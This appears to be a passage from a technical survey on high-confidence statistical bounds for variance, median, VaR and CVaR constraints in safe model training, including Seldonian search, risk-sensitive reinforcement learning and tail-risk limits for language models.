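The next table compares the four methods on 10,000 records that match each population exactly, with a total failure probability of 0.05. In the last population, harms are close enough to 0 that we can treat them as 0. The final row places x at the VaR and uses Maurer and Pontil's bound.

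| Upper bound on CVaR at 5% | Harm spread evenly | Share above r is (1 − r)⁹ | Almost no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.975 | 0.355 | 0 |
| Brown | 1 | 0.557 | 0.202 |
| DKW-based | 0.986 | 0.528 | 0.245 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 1 | 0.477 | 0.024 |
| Fixed cutoff | 0.979 | 0.379 | 0.017 |

The fixed cutoff gives the tightest bound in all three cases, but the DKW-based bound needs no separate data to choose x and holds for every α at once.

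The main theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues concerns models chosen with the same data that the bound uses. It is a PAC-Bayesian bound, meaning that the user specifies a probability distribution over possible models before seeing the data, and the bound is looser the further the final choice departs from that distribution. A number called the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures the departure. If a user starts with 50 equally likely models and ends up with one, KL is ln 50, or about 3.9. Write K for KL + ln(N/δ), where N is log₂(n/α) rounded up. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average CVaR of the chosen models exceeds Ĉ by at most

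√(27 Ĉ K / 5αn) + 2 Ĉ ( √(ln(N/δ) / 2αn) + ln(N/δ) / 3αn ) + 27K / 5αn

With 50 models to choose from, the bound is 0.73 for a model with an estimated CVaR of 0.355 and 0.11 for a model with an estimate of 0. A held-out test could give a much tighter bound than 0.73. The theorem is more useful for explaining why a model trained for a low CVaR on its training data can also have a low CVaR on new data. It also assumes that the user can calculate every model's loss on the same records, which is impossible when the consequences depend on the predictions.

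### Large weights

None of the formulas of Brown, Thomas and Learned-Miller, or Mhammedi and colleagues applies directly to weighted records from a behavior model. The fixed cutoff does, because weighting (R − x)⁺ by ρ gives the correct mean under the candidate:

CVaR ≤ x + E[ρ (R − x)⁺] / α

Suppose β's records have weights of 0.5 in 80% of cases and 3 in the rest, as in the earlier recommendation example, and the harm has the (1 − r)⁹ distribution after either prediction. Maurer and Pontil's bound then gives 0.408, compared with 0.379 for unweighted records. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.881, because its margin is proportional to the largest weight and dividing by α multiplies that margin by 20.

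Very large weights also make Maurer and Pontil's bound uninformative. If a weight could reach 100, the part of the margin that depends on the range would be 1.2, more than the whole scale of harm. Reducing that part to 0.05 would take about 250,000 records. A designer can avoid this by giving every prediction a reasonable probability under β before collecting the data.

Subtracting the largest possible value before weighting helps with the variance bounds but worsens the bound on conditional value at risk. Most values of (R − x)⁺ are zero, so the subtraction turns them into sizable negative numbers, and multiplying those by variable weights adds noise. In the example with weights of 0.5 and 3, the bound rises from 0.408 to 0.78.

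Rejection sampling is a reasonable alternative when the largest weight is small. With a largest weight of 3, it keeps about 3,333 of 10,000 records, which then need no weights. A fixed cutoff then gives about 0.412, nearly the same as weighting. The user can also apply any of the other formulas to the kept records.

### Using a related distribution

Pariente and Indelman prove a more general version of the DKW-based bound, in which the sample can be replaced by any distribution close enough to the true one. Suppose that Y is the harm in a simulator and that the true CDF is never more than ε below the simulator's. If no harm in either distribution exceeds b and ε is less than α, then

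CVaR(α) of R ≤ (ε/α) b + (1 − ε/α) × CVaR(α − ε) of Y

When Y is the sample of real outcomes and ε comes from DKW, the result is the bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller.

A company could remove nearly all of the sampling error by running a simulator many times. But if the simulator has the (1 − r)⁹ distribution and ε is 0.01, the bound is still 0.496, because the simulator might have missed the worst possible harm happening to 1% of people. Pariente and Indelman also allow the permitted error to differ between levels of harm. If the simulator's CDF is within 0.001 of the truth throughout the tail, the bound falls to 0.369, however inaccurate the simulator is for mild harms.

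A trustworthy ε is hard to find. Checking the simulator against 10,000 real outcomes with DKW would leave an error of at least 0.012, and the company could have used those outcomes directly instead. The method saves data only if someone can limit the simulator's error in another way, for example because the simulator is a simplified version of a calculation that takes more computing. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) applies bounds of this type to planning by an agent that observes only part of its surroundings, where limiting the error in another way may be possible.

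### Harms without a known maximum

When harm has no known maximum, an assumption about the tail can take its place, and stronger assumptions give much smaller margins.

The strongest assumption is that the shape of the distribution is known. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, point out that this makes CVaR considerably easier to estimate. If harms are normally distributed, CVaR at 5% is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations, so the user only has to estimate the mean and standard deviation. With 10,000 records, the margin is about 0.03 standard deviations. But only the assumption justifies using the whole sample to estimate the tail, and if the real tail is heavier than assumed, the calculation will not correct for it.

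A weaker assumption is that harms are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known scale σ. Sub-exponential harms may have heavier tails, like those of an exponential distribution. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, derived the first bounds for both classes. However, their result limits only the probability that the estimate is too high, and a safety test needs a limit on the probability that it is too low. The bounds also depend on the density of outcomes near the VaR, which the user doesn't know.

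Prashanth and colleagues bounded errors in both directions a year later, for heavier tails as well. They assume that E[|R|ᵖ] is below a known number u for some p between 1 and 2, and their estimator discards outcomes above a threshold that rises as records accumulate. The number of records needed for an error of at most e is proportional to

(1/αe)^(p/(p−1))

With p = 2, halving the error takes four times as many records, and with p = 1.5 it takes eight times as many. These results again contain unknown constants that depend on the distribution, so they don't give a number to compare with τ. They are enough for the paper's algorithm, which repeatedly samples several options and eliminates the one with the highest estimated CVaR, because they show how quickly its mistakes become rare.

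The sub-Gaussian bound of Mhammedi and colleagues has explicit constants, so it can be used to compute a numerical limit. For a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the true CVaR at 5% is 2.06, and with 10,000 records and a known σ of 1 the bound is about 2.76. Most of the gap comes from a term proportional to σ/α. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that a better proof could replace 1/α with 1/√α, as is already possible for outcomes with a known range.

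For heavy tails, assuming a limit B on the average squared harm, E[R²], also gives a numerical limit on CVaR. Even with no data, CVaR is at most √(B/α), which is about 4.5 when B = 1 and α = 0.05. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) bounds how far the sample estimate can fall below the true CVaR under such an assumption. With 10,000 records and B = 1, the margin is 0.77. The paper also covers distributions where only a lower power of the harm has a finite average, but the error then shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

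A fixed cutoff x does slightly better. If x ≥ 0, (R − x)⁺ is never negative and its average square is at most B. Its true mean then exceeds the sample average by more than √(2B ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ, which follows from the inequality e⁻ʸ ≤ 1 − y + y²/2 for y ≥ 0. Dividing by α gives a margin of 0.49 in the same example. The calculation needs no maximum outcome, because extremely large outcomes can only make the sample average too high, and B limits how much harm the sample could have missed.

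*Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) shows that discarding outcomes above a threshold c lowers the CVaR by at most B/(αc), as long as c is above the VaR. With B = 1, α = 0.05 and c = 100, the reduction is at most 0.2, so a user who prefers to discard extreme outcomes can apply a bound for outcomes with a maximum of 100 and add 0.2 to the result.

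The user cannot confirm any of these tail assumptions from the records. If one person in ten thousand had a harm of 1,000, the average squared harm would be at least 100, yet 37% of samples of 10,000 would contain no one with that harm. The user therefore has to justify B from knowledge of how the harm arises, such as a cap on the size of a loan or the dose of a drug. Such a cap often sets a maximum harm, in which case the bounds for a known range apply.

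## Training a model to meet these limits

The bounds on the variance, median and CVaR are used to test one candidate model at a time, but a training method must also find a candidate that can pass. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues) describes software for algorithms like Theia and notes that the search for a candidate offers no guarantee. Because of the held-out test, a poor search doesn't make the method unsafe, but the method may still return "No Solution Found" when acceptable models exist.

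### How Theia searches for a candidate

Theia assigns a cost to every model it considers and looks for the lowest. The cost function, which Weber and colleagues give in an appendix, first predicts the result of the held-out test. It computes ρR − τ for each search record, takes the average Z̄ and the standard deviation s, and forms

U⁺ = Z̄ + 2 (s / √m) t

where m is the size of the held-out set and t is the quantile that the real test uses. If U⁺ is at or below −ξ/4, where ξ is a small positive constant, the cost is the model's prediction loss on the search records. Otherwise the cost is ℓ_max + U⁺, where ℓ_max is the largest loss of any model on those records. Theia thus prefers the most accurate of the models it expects to pass, and if it expects none to pass, the one closest to passing.

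The factor of 2 compensates for the search's tendency to favor models that do well by chance on its own records. Weber and colleagues chose the factor by experiment. In the earlier example, where the t margin is 0.03, the search looks for an estimated mean at least 0.06 below τ.

In the published pseudocode, m counts all held-out records, although the real test for a group uses only that group's records. This matters to anyone who adds new limits. For a group that makes up a quarter of the data, the real margin is twice what the search assumes, which cancels the factor of 2. Smaller groups will cause unnecessary refusals.

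Second, with several constraints, the cost of a model that is likely to fail is ℓ_max plus the sum of all the bounds. A very low bound on one constraint can then offset a violation of another. If one bound is 1 above its limit and another is 20 below, the cost is ℓ_max − 19, which may be lower than the cost of any acceptable model. The risk is greatest when the limits have different units, as the mean and the variance do. Adding only the positive bounds would solve this.

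The cost function has no separate penalty for straying far from the behavior model β, and relies on large weights to raise a distant candidate's U⁺. This doesn't work if the candidate avoids the recorded predictions altogether. Suppose everyone has a harm of 10 whatever the prediction, and the limit is 5. A flexible model could learn to predict the opposite of β's recorded prediction for every search record. Its weights on those records would all be 0, so its estimated harm and s would also be 0, and U⁺ would be −5. The held-out test would almost certainly reject this model, but the search's one candidate would have been wasted. A simple safeguard is to require an average weight close to 1 on the search records.

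### What changes for each limit

The fixed-center, exceedance and fixed-cutoff forms turn the new limits into limits on averages, so the structure of Theia stays the same.

| Limit on | Value to average | Highest average allowed | Constant chosen from the search records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ρR | τ | none |
| Variance | ρ(R − c)² | τ | c, the candidate's estimated mean |
| Median | ρ1{R > τ} | 1/2 | none |
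| VaR at level α | ρ1{R > τ} | α | none |
| CVaR at level α | x + ρ(R − x)⁺/α | τ | x, the candidate's estimated VaR |

For each model it considers, the search would then:

1. compute the weights ρ on the search records;
2. estimate c or x from the weighted records, if the limit needs one;
3. average the values in the table, add the inflated margin and subtract the highest average allowed, which gives U⁺;
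4. assign the cost as before.

At the end, the method fixes both the chosen model and its constant before using the held-out records. The constant must be chosen for that model, because β's mean or VaR may be far from the model's own.

The margin should come from the bound that the real test will use, such as Maurer and Pontil's. The factor of 2 may also need to change. With 600 search records and α = 0.05, only about 30 records have a harm above x, so a low estimate of CVaR is more likely than a low estimate of the mean to be due to chance.

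### Gradients of the three quantities

Theia searches with an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a model's parameters and favors those that give lower values of the objective it minimizes. Training a large model usually requires gradients, which give the direction in which a small parameter change has the most effect. Below, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters.

The exceedance count has no useful gradient when R is calculated directly from the model's output, as a prediction error is, because a tiny change in the parameters usually moves no case across τ. Weighted records avoid this problem because the recorded R is fixed and only ρ changes. The average of ρ1{R > τ} therefore changes smoothly as long as the model's probabilities do. But neither the count nor this gradient depends on how far R exceeds τ.

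For the variance, the difficulty is a product of two averages:

∇σ² = E[R² ∇log π] − 2μ∇μ

*Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) explains that a single observed sequence of decisions cannot give an unbiased estimate of μ∇μ, just as a single observation cannot give a variance. Its algorithm keeps running estimates of the mean and variance and updates them faster than it updates the model.

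Measuring squared deviations from a fixed number c, instead of from the mean, avoids the product of expectations in the variance's gradient. The gradient of E[(R − c)²] is ∇σ² + 2(μ − c)∇μ, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the outcome R. When c equals the current mean, the second term is zero and only the gradient of the variance remains. A search can therefore set c to an estimate of the mean, take a step with c held constant, and then estimate the mean again.

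Even with exact gradients, a variance limit can trap the search. In an example from the same paper, two choices in a row each add 1 or −1 to a total. If both choices are fixed, the total is −2, 0 or 2 and has no variance, but any average in between requires random choices. With a variance limit of 0.5, small steps cannot lead from 0 to 2, because the variance reaches at least 1 on the way.

For CVaR, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a gradient formula. Written for harms, it is

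∇CVaR = E[(R − VaR) ∇log π | R ≥ VaR]

This is also the gradient of the fixed-cutoff form when x is the VaR. Subtracting the VaR is necessary because a change in the model also changes which cases are in the worst fraction α. Suppose a model causes a harm of 100 with probability 1% and about 20 otherwise. At α = 0.05, the true gradient with respect to that probability is 1,600. Averaging over the worst 5% without subtracting the VaR gives about 1,980. If every harm were 1,000 higher, the true gradient would still be 1,600, but the average without the subtraction would give about 21,200.

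The estimate uses only about αN of N records, so it is noisy when α is small. Its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues reduced the noise by sampling bad outcomes more often and reweighting them, which requires control over how the data are generated. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a quantile term to the CVaR objective so that all the data contribute to training. In its experiments, this method sometimes found good low-risk policies where others failed.

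### Methods from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model called a policy makes a series of decisions and learns from their results. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, minimize average cost under a limit on the CVaR of a second cost. They add the CVaR violation to the objective, multiplied by a price λ, and treat the cutoff x as a variable to optimize. Each round collects new results from the current policy and makes three updates:

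- x rises if more than a fraction α of the results are at or above it, and otherwise falls;
- the policy moves toward a lower average cost plus λ/α times the average excess over x;
- λ rises while the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit, and falls when it is below.

The updates to x use the largest steps and those to λ the smallest, so x has nearly converged for the current policy before the policy changes much. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if some policy meets the limit with some margin. A similar algorithm handles limits on VaR.

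The theorem applies as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so it gives no probability that the policy meets the limit after any particular number of rounds. The algorithm also has to try each intermediate policy, including unacceptable ones, which is harmless in a simulator but not with loan applicants. The results of Tamar and colleagues on the variance and CVaR have the same limitations.

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, developed an algorithm to find a policy with a good CVaR from less experience. It moves some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one, and moves more for decisions it has rarely tried. This makes those decisions look attractive, so the algorithm explores them. It learned faster than simpler exploration methods in simulations of machine replacement, diabetes and HIV treatment. Weber and colleagues cite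 this paper when they suggest CVaR for risk-sensitive applications, but its confidence bound is on the wrong side for a safety test because it makes CVaR look better than it probably is. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that finite-sample guarantees for this kind of policy optimization are still missing.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses a cautious, CVaR-based estimate of cost to update both the policy and the penalty weight λ. In simulated navigation tasks, average costs settled below the limit during training and testing, but this result is experimental and not a guarantee.

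Any of these methods could guide the search using weighted search records instead of new trials. Their convergence theorems would then no longer apply, but the held-out test would remain valid.

Chandak and colleagues showed how to bound a model's outcomes but not how to train a model to meet those limits, and recent papers have only partly addressed this. Bourigault and Bourigault choose from a fixed list of routers, and Wan, Li and Wu bound a whole class of policies at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the search and held-out test to language models. None of these papers tests a version of Theia with a variance or CVaR limit.

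### How a search exploits the wording of a limit

Training improves its main objective as far as the limit allows, so whatever the limit leaves out can get much worse. Suppose a platform shows each user one of three kinds of post:

| Post | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 2 |
| Provocative | 2 | 10 |
| Extreme | 12 | 60 |

Everyone now sees mild posts. The platform trains a new model for maximum engagement, with a single limit of 10 on one measure of harm. With unlimited data, the best models are:

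| Limit of 10 on | Posts shown | Engagement | Mean harm | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86% mild, 14% extreme | 2.5 | 10 | 60 |
| Median | 50% provocative, 50% extreme | 7 | 35 | 60 |
| 95th percentile | 95% provocative, 5% extreme | 2.5 | 12.5 | 60 |
| CVaR at 5% | all provocative | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | all extreme | 12 | 60 | 60 |

The median limit lets half the users see extreme posts. With finite data the share would be slightly lower, because the model needs a margin to pass the test. The variance limit lets everyone see extreme posts. The CVaR limit excludes them but lets everyone's harm rise from 2 to 10. Adding a limit of 4 on the mean would reduce the share of provocative posts to 25%, and the other users would see mild ones.

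The search also reduces harm wherever doing so lowers engagement the least. Under a median limit, lowering one user's harm from 12 to 10 counts as much as lowering another's from 90 to 10, so the search will make the first change if it loses less engagement.

### Trying again after a refusal

If a candidate fails the held-out test, the user may want to try another. Suppose ten unacceptable candidates each have a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the candidates are all tested on the same records, the results are not independent, and the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It can be higher if the user studies those records before choosing the next candidate.

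The user has to divide δ among the attempts as well as use new test records for each one, since the 40% figure already assumes independent tests. For example, the user could allow δ/2 for the first attempt, δ/4 for the second and so on.

With δ divided in this way, the user can reuse the same test records for several attempts, provided they learn only that the last candidate failed. They would then have tried the same next candidate after any failure, so the test records did not influence the list. This no longer holds if the user sees how narrowly a candidate failed. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which tests rules for clinical decisions, fixes its list of candidates before looking at test results. It divides the permitted failure probability equally among all candidates and constraints, and the user may then choose any candidate that passes. For ten candidates, this makes Hoeffding's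 margin about a third wider.

Holm's method is less strict than dividing δ equally among the candidates. For each candidate, the user finds the smallest δ at which it would pass, called its p-value. With K candidates, the smallest p-value must be at most δ/K, the next at most δ/(K − 1), and so on until one fails. If three candidates have p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and δ is 0.05, equal division accepts only the first, while Holm's method accepts all three. The method is valid because, if u candidates are unacceptable, all u are still on the list when it reaches the first of them. The threshold at that point is at most δ/u, so the chance of accepting any unacceptable candidate is at most δ.

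Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, used this method to choose among 24 language-model configurations. They used one set of prompts to propose a limit for each configuration's 10% score quantile and another set to test the limits. The limit for the chosen configuration was correct in 96.4% of 500 trials, against a target of 95%, and averaged 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than with equal division. The guarantee covers scores from AI judges, not consequences for people, for which they recommend importance-weighted bounds where overlap holds.

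If the user can rank the candidates in advance, they can test each one in order at the full δ and stop at the first failure. To accept any unacceptable candidate, the user must first accept the earliest unacceptable one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests the settings of a prediction system this way. For repercussions, the list could be mixtures that follow the candidate with probability 10%, then 20%, and so on, and otherwise follow β. If the candidate's largest weight is 10, the 20% mixture's largest weight is only 2.8. But without some slack between β's level and τ, the first mixture will usually fail.

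*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the records both to choose a policy and to test it. It adds random noise to the choice so that no single record can affect it much, then widens the confidence bounds to account for the choice's remaining dependence on the records. In tests on personalized text messages, this method detected acceptable policies up to 300% more often than other approaches. The guarantees apply to averages, for policies chosen from a finite list. A median limit fits this form directly, and variance and CVaR limits do too if the user fixes c and x in advance.

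A company that keeps replacing its model faces a similar problem over time. If each new model is allowed to be one point worse than the last, harm can rise by ten points in ten updates. *TAME* (2026) shows that losses can accumulate this way when there are several objectives and each test compares the new model only with its predecessor. The alternative is to compare each new model with the original.

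### Whether enough data will produce a model

Theia is consistent, meaning that with enough data it will produce an acceptable model if one exists with some slack. The proof first shows that the bounds converge to g for each model, then extends this to all models at once by assuming that similar models have similar costs. This assumption allows costs to jump between separate regions of the parameter space.

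For the median, smoothness depends on how the user writes the objective. Suppose that 50.1% of people have a harm of 5 and the rest have a harm of 100. If the first share falls to 49.9%, the median jumps from 5 to 100, but the exceedance rate at τ = 5 rises by only 0.2 percentage points. If the weights are bounded, the exceedance form is an average of bounded values, so the proof applies as it does to the mean. The slack must then be in the exceedance rate, so a median far below τ isn't enough if almost half of the outcomes are above τ.

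The proof also extends to the variance and CVaR if the search treats c or x as one more parameter of the model. If the outcomes and weights have known bounds, the values in the test are again bounded averages that change smoothly with every parameter. If an acceptable model has some slack, setting c to its mean or x to its VaR preserves that slack. If the user instead fixes c before training, the variance bound converges to σ² + (μ − c)², and Theia may reject an acceptable model however much data it has.

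The theorem assumes that the search finds the model with the lowest cost, which neither an evolution strategy nor gradient descent can guarantee. Weber and colleagues prove the theorem for one constraint and say that extending it to several is straightforward. However, the extension needs a corrected cost function, because the published one sums the bounds, and an unacceptable model can then have the lowest cost however much data is used.

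## Limits on the worst outputs of language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt and draws one, much as a stochastic classifier draws a label. The repercussion is what happens to people after someone reads the response or acts on it, for example whether a patient who asked about a drug took a dangerous dose. Almost all the work on language models instead puts limits on a score that a person or another program gives to the text itself, because such scores are easier to obtain.

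The choice of statistical methods depends on whether a company is measuring the scores of a model's responses or their consequences. The company can score a new model's responses to held-out prompts and treat the scores as unweighted data. To judge the new model's consequences from an old model's records, it needs importance weights.

### High-confidence safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In a variant called Safe RLHF, people judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgments are used to train a reward model, and the harmfulness judgments are used to train a cost model. HC-RLHF, the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from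 Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combines Safe RLHF with a candidate search and held-out test like Theia's.

The cost model gives each response y to a prompt x a number C(x,y), chosen so that

Pr(people find y more harmful than y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(x,y′) − C(x,y)))

HC-RLHF limits the mean of this number, so g = E[C] − τ. The search maximizes the reward, with a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the held-out t-test uses the cost model's scores for the candidate's responses to new prompts. (The published pseudocode compares the bound on the cost with zero instead of τ, which is too lenient when τ is negative.)

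The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest, each with 1,000 training prompts, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test and met the limit on a large separate dataset, so there was no bad candidate for the test to reject. A single run with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts compared five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

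It is unclear what a cost of zero means in this method. The formula above uses only the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the cost of every response to one prompt would not change any predicted judgment. The comparisons therefore do not establish where harm begins, or whether a bad response to one prompt is worse than a bad response to another. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits them. This omission would matter even more for a tail limit, because finding the worst 1% requires ranking responses to different prompts.

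### Replacing the mean cost

A quantile limit would be easy to add to the held-out test. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the binomial test accepts a limit of τ on the 99th percentile if at most 31 responses have a cost above τ. One of the HC-RLHF models had costs above zero for 2% to 3% of its responses, or about 100 in 4,000. It would fail a limit of zero on the 99th percentile but pass the same limit on the 95th, where about 180 responses can have costs above zero. The test should count only one response per prompt, because ten responses to each of 400 prompts are not 4,000 independent observations.

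A CVaR limit would also need a maximum cost, and the cost model has none. The designer could, for example, count every cost above 20 as 20. With a fixed cutoff of 0 and 4,000 prompts, the part of Maurer and Pontil's margin that depends on the range would then be 0.7 for the worst 5% of responses and 3.5 for the worst 1%, before adding the part that depends on the spread.

The search would have to change too, because a batch of 100 responses contains on average only one from the worst 1%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this inefficiency as a central challenge of training for CVaR, and its method samples low-reward responses more often. A search can do this without correcting for the extra low-reward responses, but the held-out test needs either ordinary samples or that correction.

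### Training for a better tail

Researchers have trained language models for tail measures, but without a held-out test. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on mean cost with a comparison between the new model's whole cost distribution and the starting model's. With Q for the quantiles of cost, they require

∫ w(q) (Q_start(q) − Q_new(q))⁺ dq ≥ κ, with q running from 0 to 1

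where κ is the required improvement and the weights w(q) determine which quantiles matter. For CVaR, all the weight is on the worst fraction α.

The requirement counts only improvements. Suppose that, within the worst 5% of responses, the new model lowers the cost by 15 for the milder four fifths and raises it by 80 for the worst fifth. The integral is 0.8 × 15 = 12, which meets a requirement of 10, but CVaR rises by 0.2 × 80 − 12 = 4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that CVaR is certain to fall by κ only if no quantile in the tail gets worse. They expect such deteriorations to fade as training proceeds.

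Experiments with the method used a 3-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. The cost model classified 97% of responses as safe with the CVaR weights, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, and the reward model rated its responses as less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds.

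*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to improve the average reward of its worst fraction α of responses, with α fixed in advance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model for many values of α, so that a user can choose α when running it. They trained a 70-million-parameter model at five values from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. At α = 0.2, the average harm score of the worst responses (lower is better) was 2.83 before training and −8.54 after it, close to the −8.58 of a model trained only for that value.

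The choice of α during training made a large difference. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the average toxicity of the worst 20% of responses was 0.460 for the untrained model, 0.292 for a fixed-level model trained at α = 0.9 (close to training for the mean), and 0.105 for the adjustable model. None of these tests went below α = 0.1, so they provide no evidence about rarer failures. Liu and colleagues prove that training converges, but not that the resulting model meets any limit.

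Their objective also differs from the CVaR of all responses because it takes the CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If one prompt in 100 always produces a harm of 100 and the others never do any harm, this average is 1 at every CVaR level, while the CVaR at 5% over all responses is 20. The per-prompt average can never exceed the overall CVaR, so the overall tail may be unacceptable even when the average is low.

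### Choosing prompts and filtering responses

Two methods offer a confidence guarantee without changing the model. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) chooses among system prompts, the standing instructions that a company puts before each user's message. It scores the responses under each system prompt and uses the statistics of Quantile Risk Control to bound the chosen measure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every system prompt it returns meets the limit.

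In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for a chatbot using 3,500 user messages. They required the 92.5% quantile of toxicity to be at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05. The system prompt with the most helpful responses exceeded this limit on new data, while the most helpful prompt that passed the test stayed within it. The response at the 92.5% quantile was advice on sabotaging a roller coaster for the first prompt and a definition of a honky-tonk for the second.

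Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit the VaR or CVaR of human ratings by filtering responses with a cheaper machine score. The calibration has four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each calibration prompt, and people rate all of them.
2. For each possible threshold on the machine score, the method keeps the responses below it and records the worst human rating among them.
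3. It computes an upper bound on the VaR or CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts.
4. It raises the threshold until the bound would exceed the limit.

Raising the threshold can only add responses, so the worst rating never falls and the method can try many thresholds without dividing δ among them. The guarantee holds however much the machine scores differ from people's ratings, but the filter rejects more responses when they differ more.

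Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and set δ to 0.05. Average CVaR on the remaining prompts stayed within limits of 0.15 to 0.35 for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of responses. The versions based on DKW and Berk–Jones are valid for finite samples, while the least cautious version, which came closest to the limits, uses a normal approximation, and its guarantee holds only as the number of prompts goes to infinity.

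The "human" ratings in this experiment came from an existing toxicity classifier rather than people, and the machine scores came from a copy of that classifier retrained on biased data. Real ratings would be expensive, since 6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 usable responses each could require 192,000 of them. The guarantee also relies on counting a refusal as harmless when none of a prompt's responses passes the filter. If a company keeps sampling until a response passes, as Chen and colleagues suggest for deployment, its model will answer some prompts that were counted as refusals during calibration.

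### Two kinds of guarantee

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an old, safe model to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The method caps the new model's probability for each response at b times the old model's and rescales the result, so raising b moves the result away from the old model and towards the new one. It raises b until a weighted average of the recorded losses, plus an allowance for the next case, would exceed τ.

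If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss L in the next case satisfies

E[L] ≤ τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen b would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced by another. The expectation averages over the calibration data as well as over new cases. HC-RLHF and Prompt Risk Control instead limit the probability of returning a model whose own average loss, or other chosen measure, is too high.

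Suppose τ is 0.1 and a method returns a model with a mean loss of 0.05 for 90% of possible calibration datasets and one with a mean loss of 0.5 for the other 10%. The average loss is 0.095, so the method meets the limit on expected loss, yet one run in ten returns a model with five times the permitted loss. A method can also meet the high-probability guarantee but not the limit on expected loss. With δ = 0.05, it could return a model with a loss of 0.1 in 95% of runs and one with a loss of 1 in the rest, so the average loss would be 0.145, which is above τ.

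A user can convert the first guarantee into the second by setting a much lower target for the average loss. If losses are never negative and their overall average is at most δτ, then Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction δ of runs return a model with a mean loss above τ. For τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the target would be 0.005.

Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method on medical answers, which filters individual claims instead of changing the model. Their filter and one with the stronger 1 − δ guarantee both kept the share of false claims within the limit, but the filter with the stronger guarantee retained fewer of the true claims.

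Conformal Policy Control could in principle limit measured consequences, because it uses records of what happened under the old model. It could also limit a quantile if the loss were the exceedance indicator. But the only experiment with a generator resembling a language model used a 14-million-parameter network that wrote artificial sequences of 32 tokens (in ordinary text, a token is a word or part of a word). Without control, over 80% of the network's sequences eventually broke the task's rules. The limits that improved its performance still allowed more than 60% to break them.

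### Importance weights for long responses

The weight of a whole response is the product of one ratio for each token, so small differences between two models compound. Suppose that at every token the ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability under the old model. The average squared weight is then 1.01 to the power of the number of tokens. Dividing the number of records by this average gives a rough estimate of how many unweighted records would provide the same information.

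| Tokens in the response | Average squared weight | What 100,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.4 | 73,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 37,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 5 |

For responses of 500 tokens, a limit on the worst 5% would then depend on about 35 effective records. Prinster and colleagues avoid this problem by capping the weights, which keeps the deployed model close to the old one. The deployed model therefore loses some of the new model's improvement.

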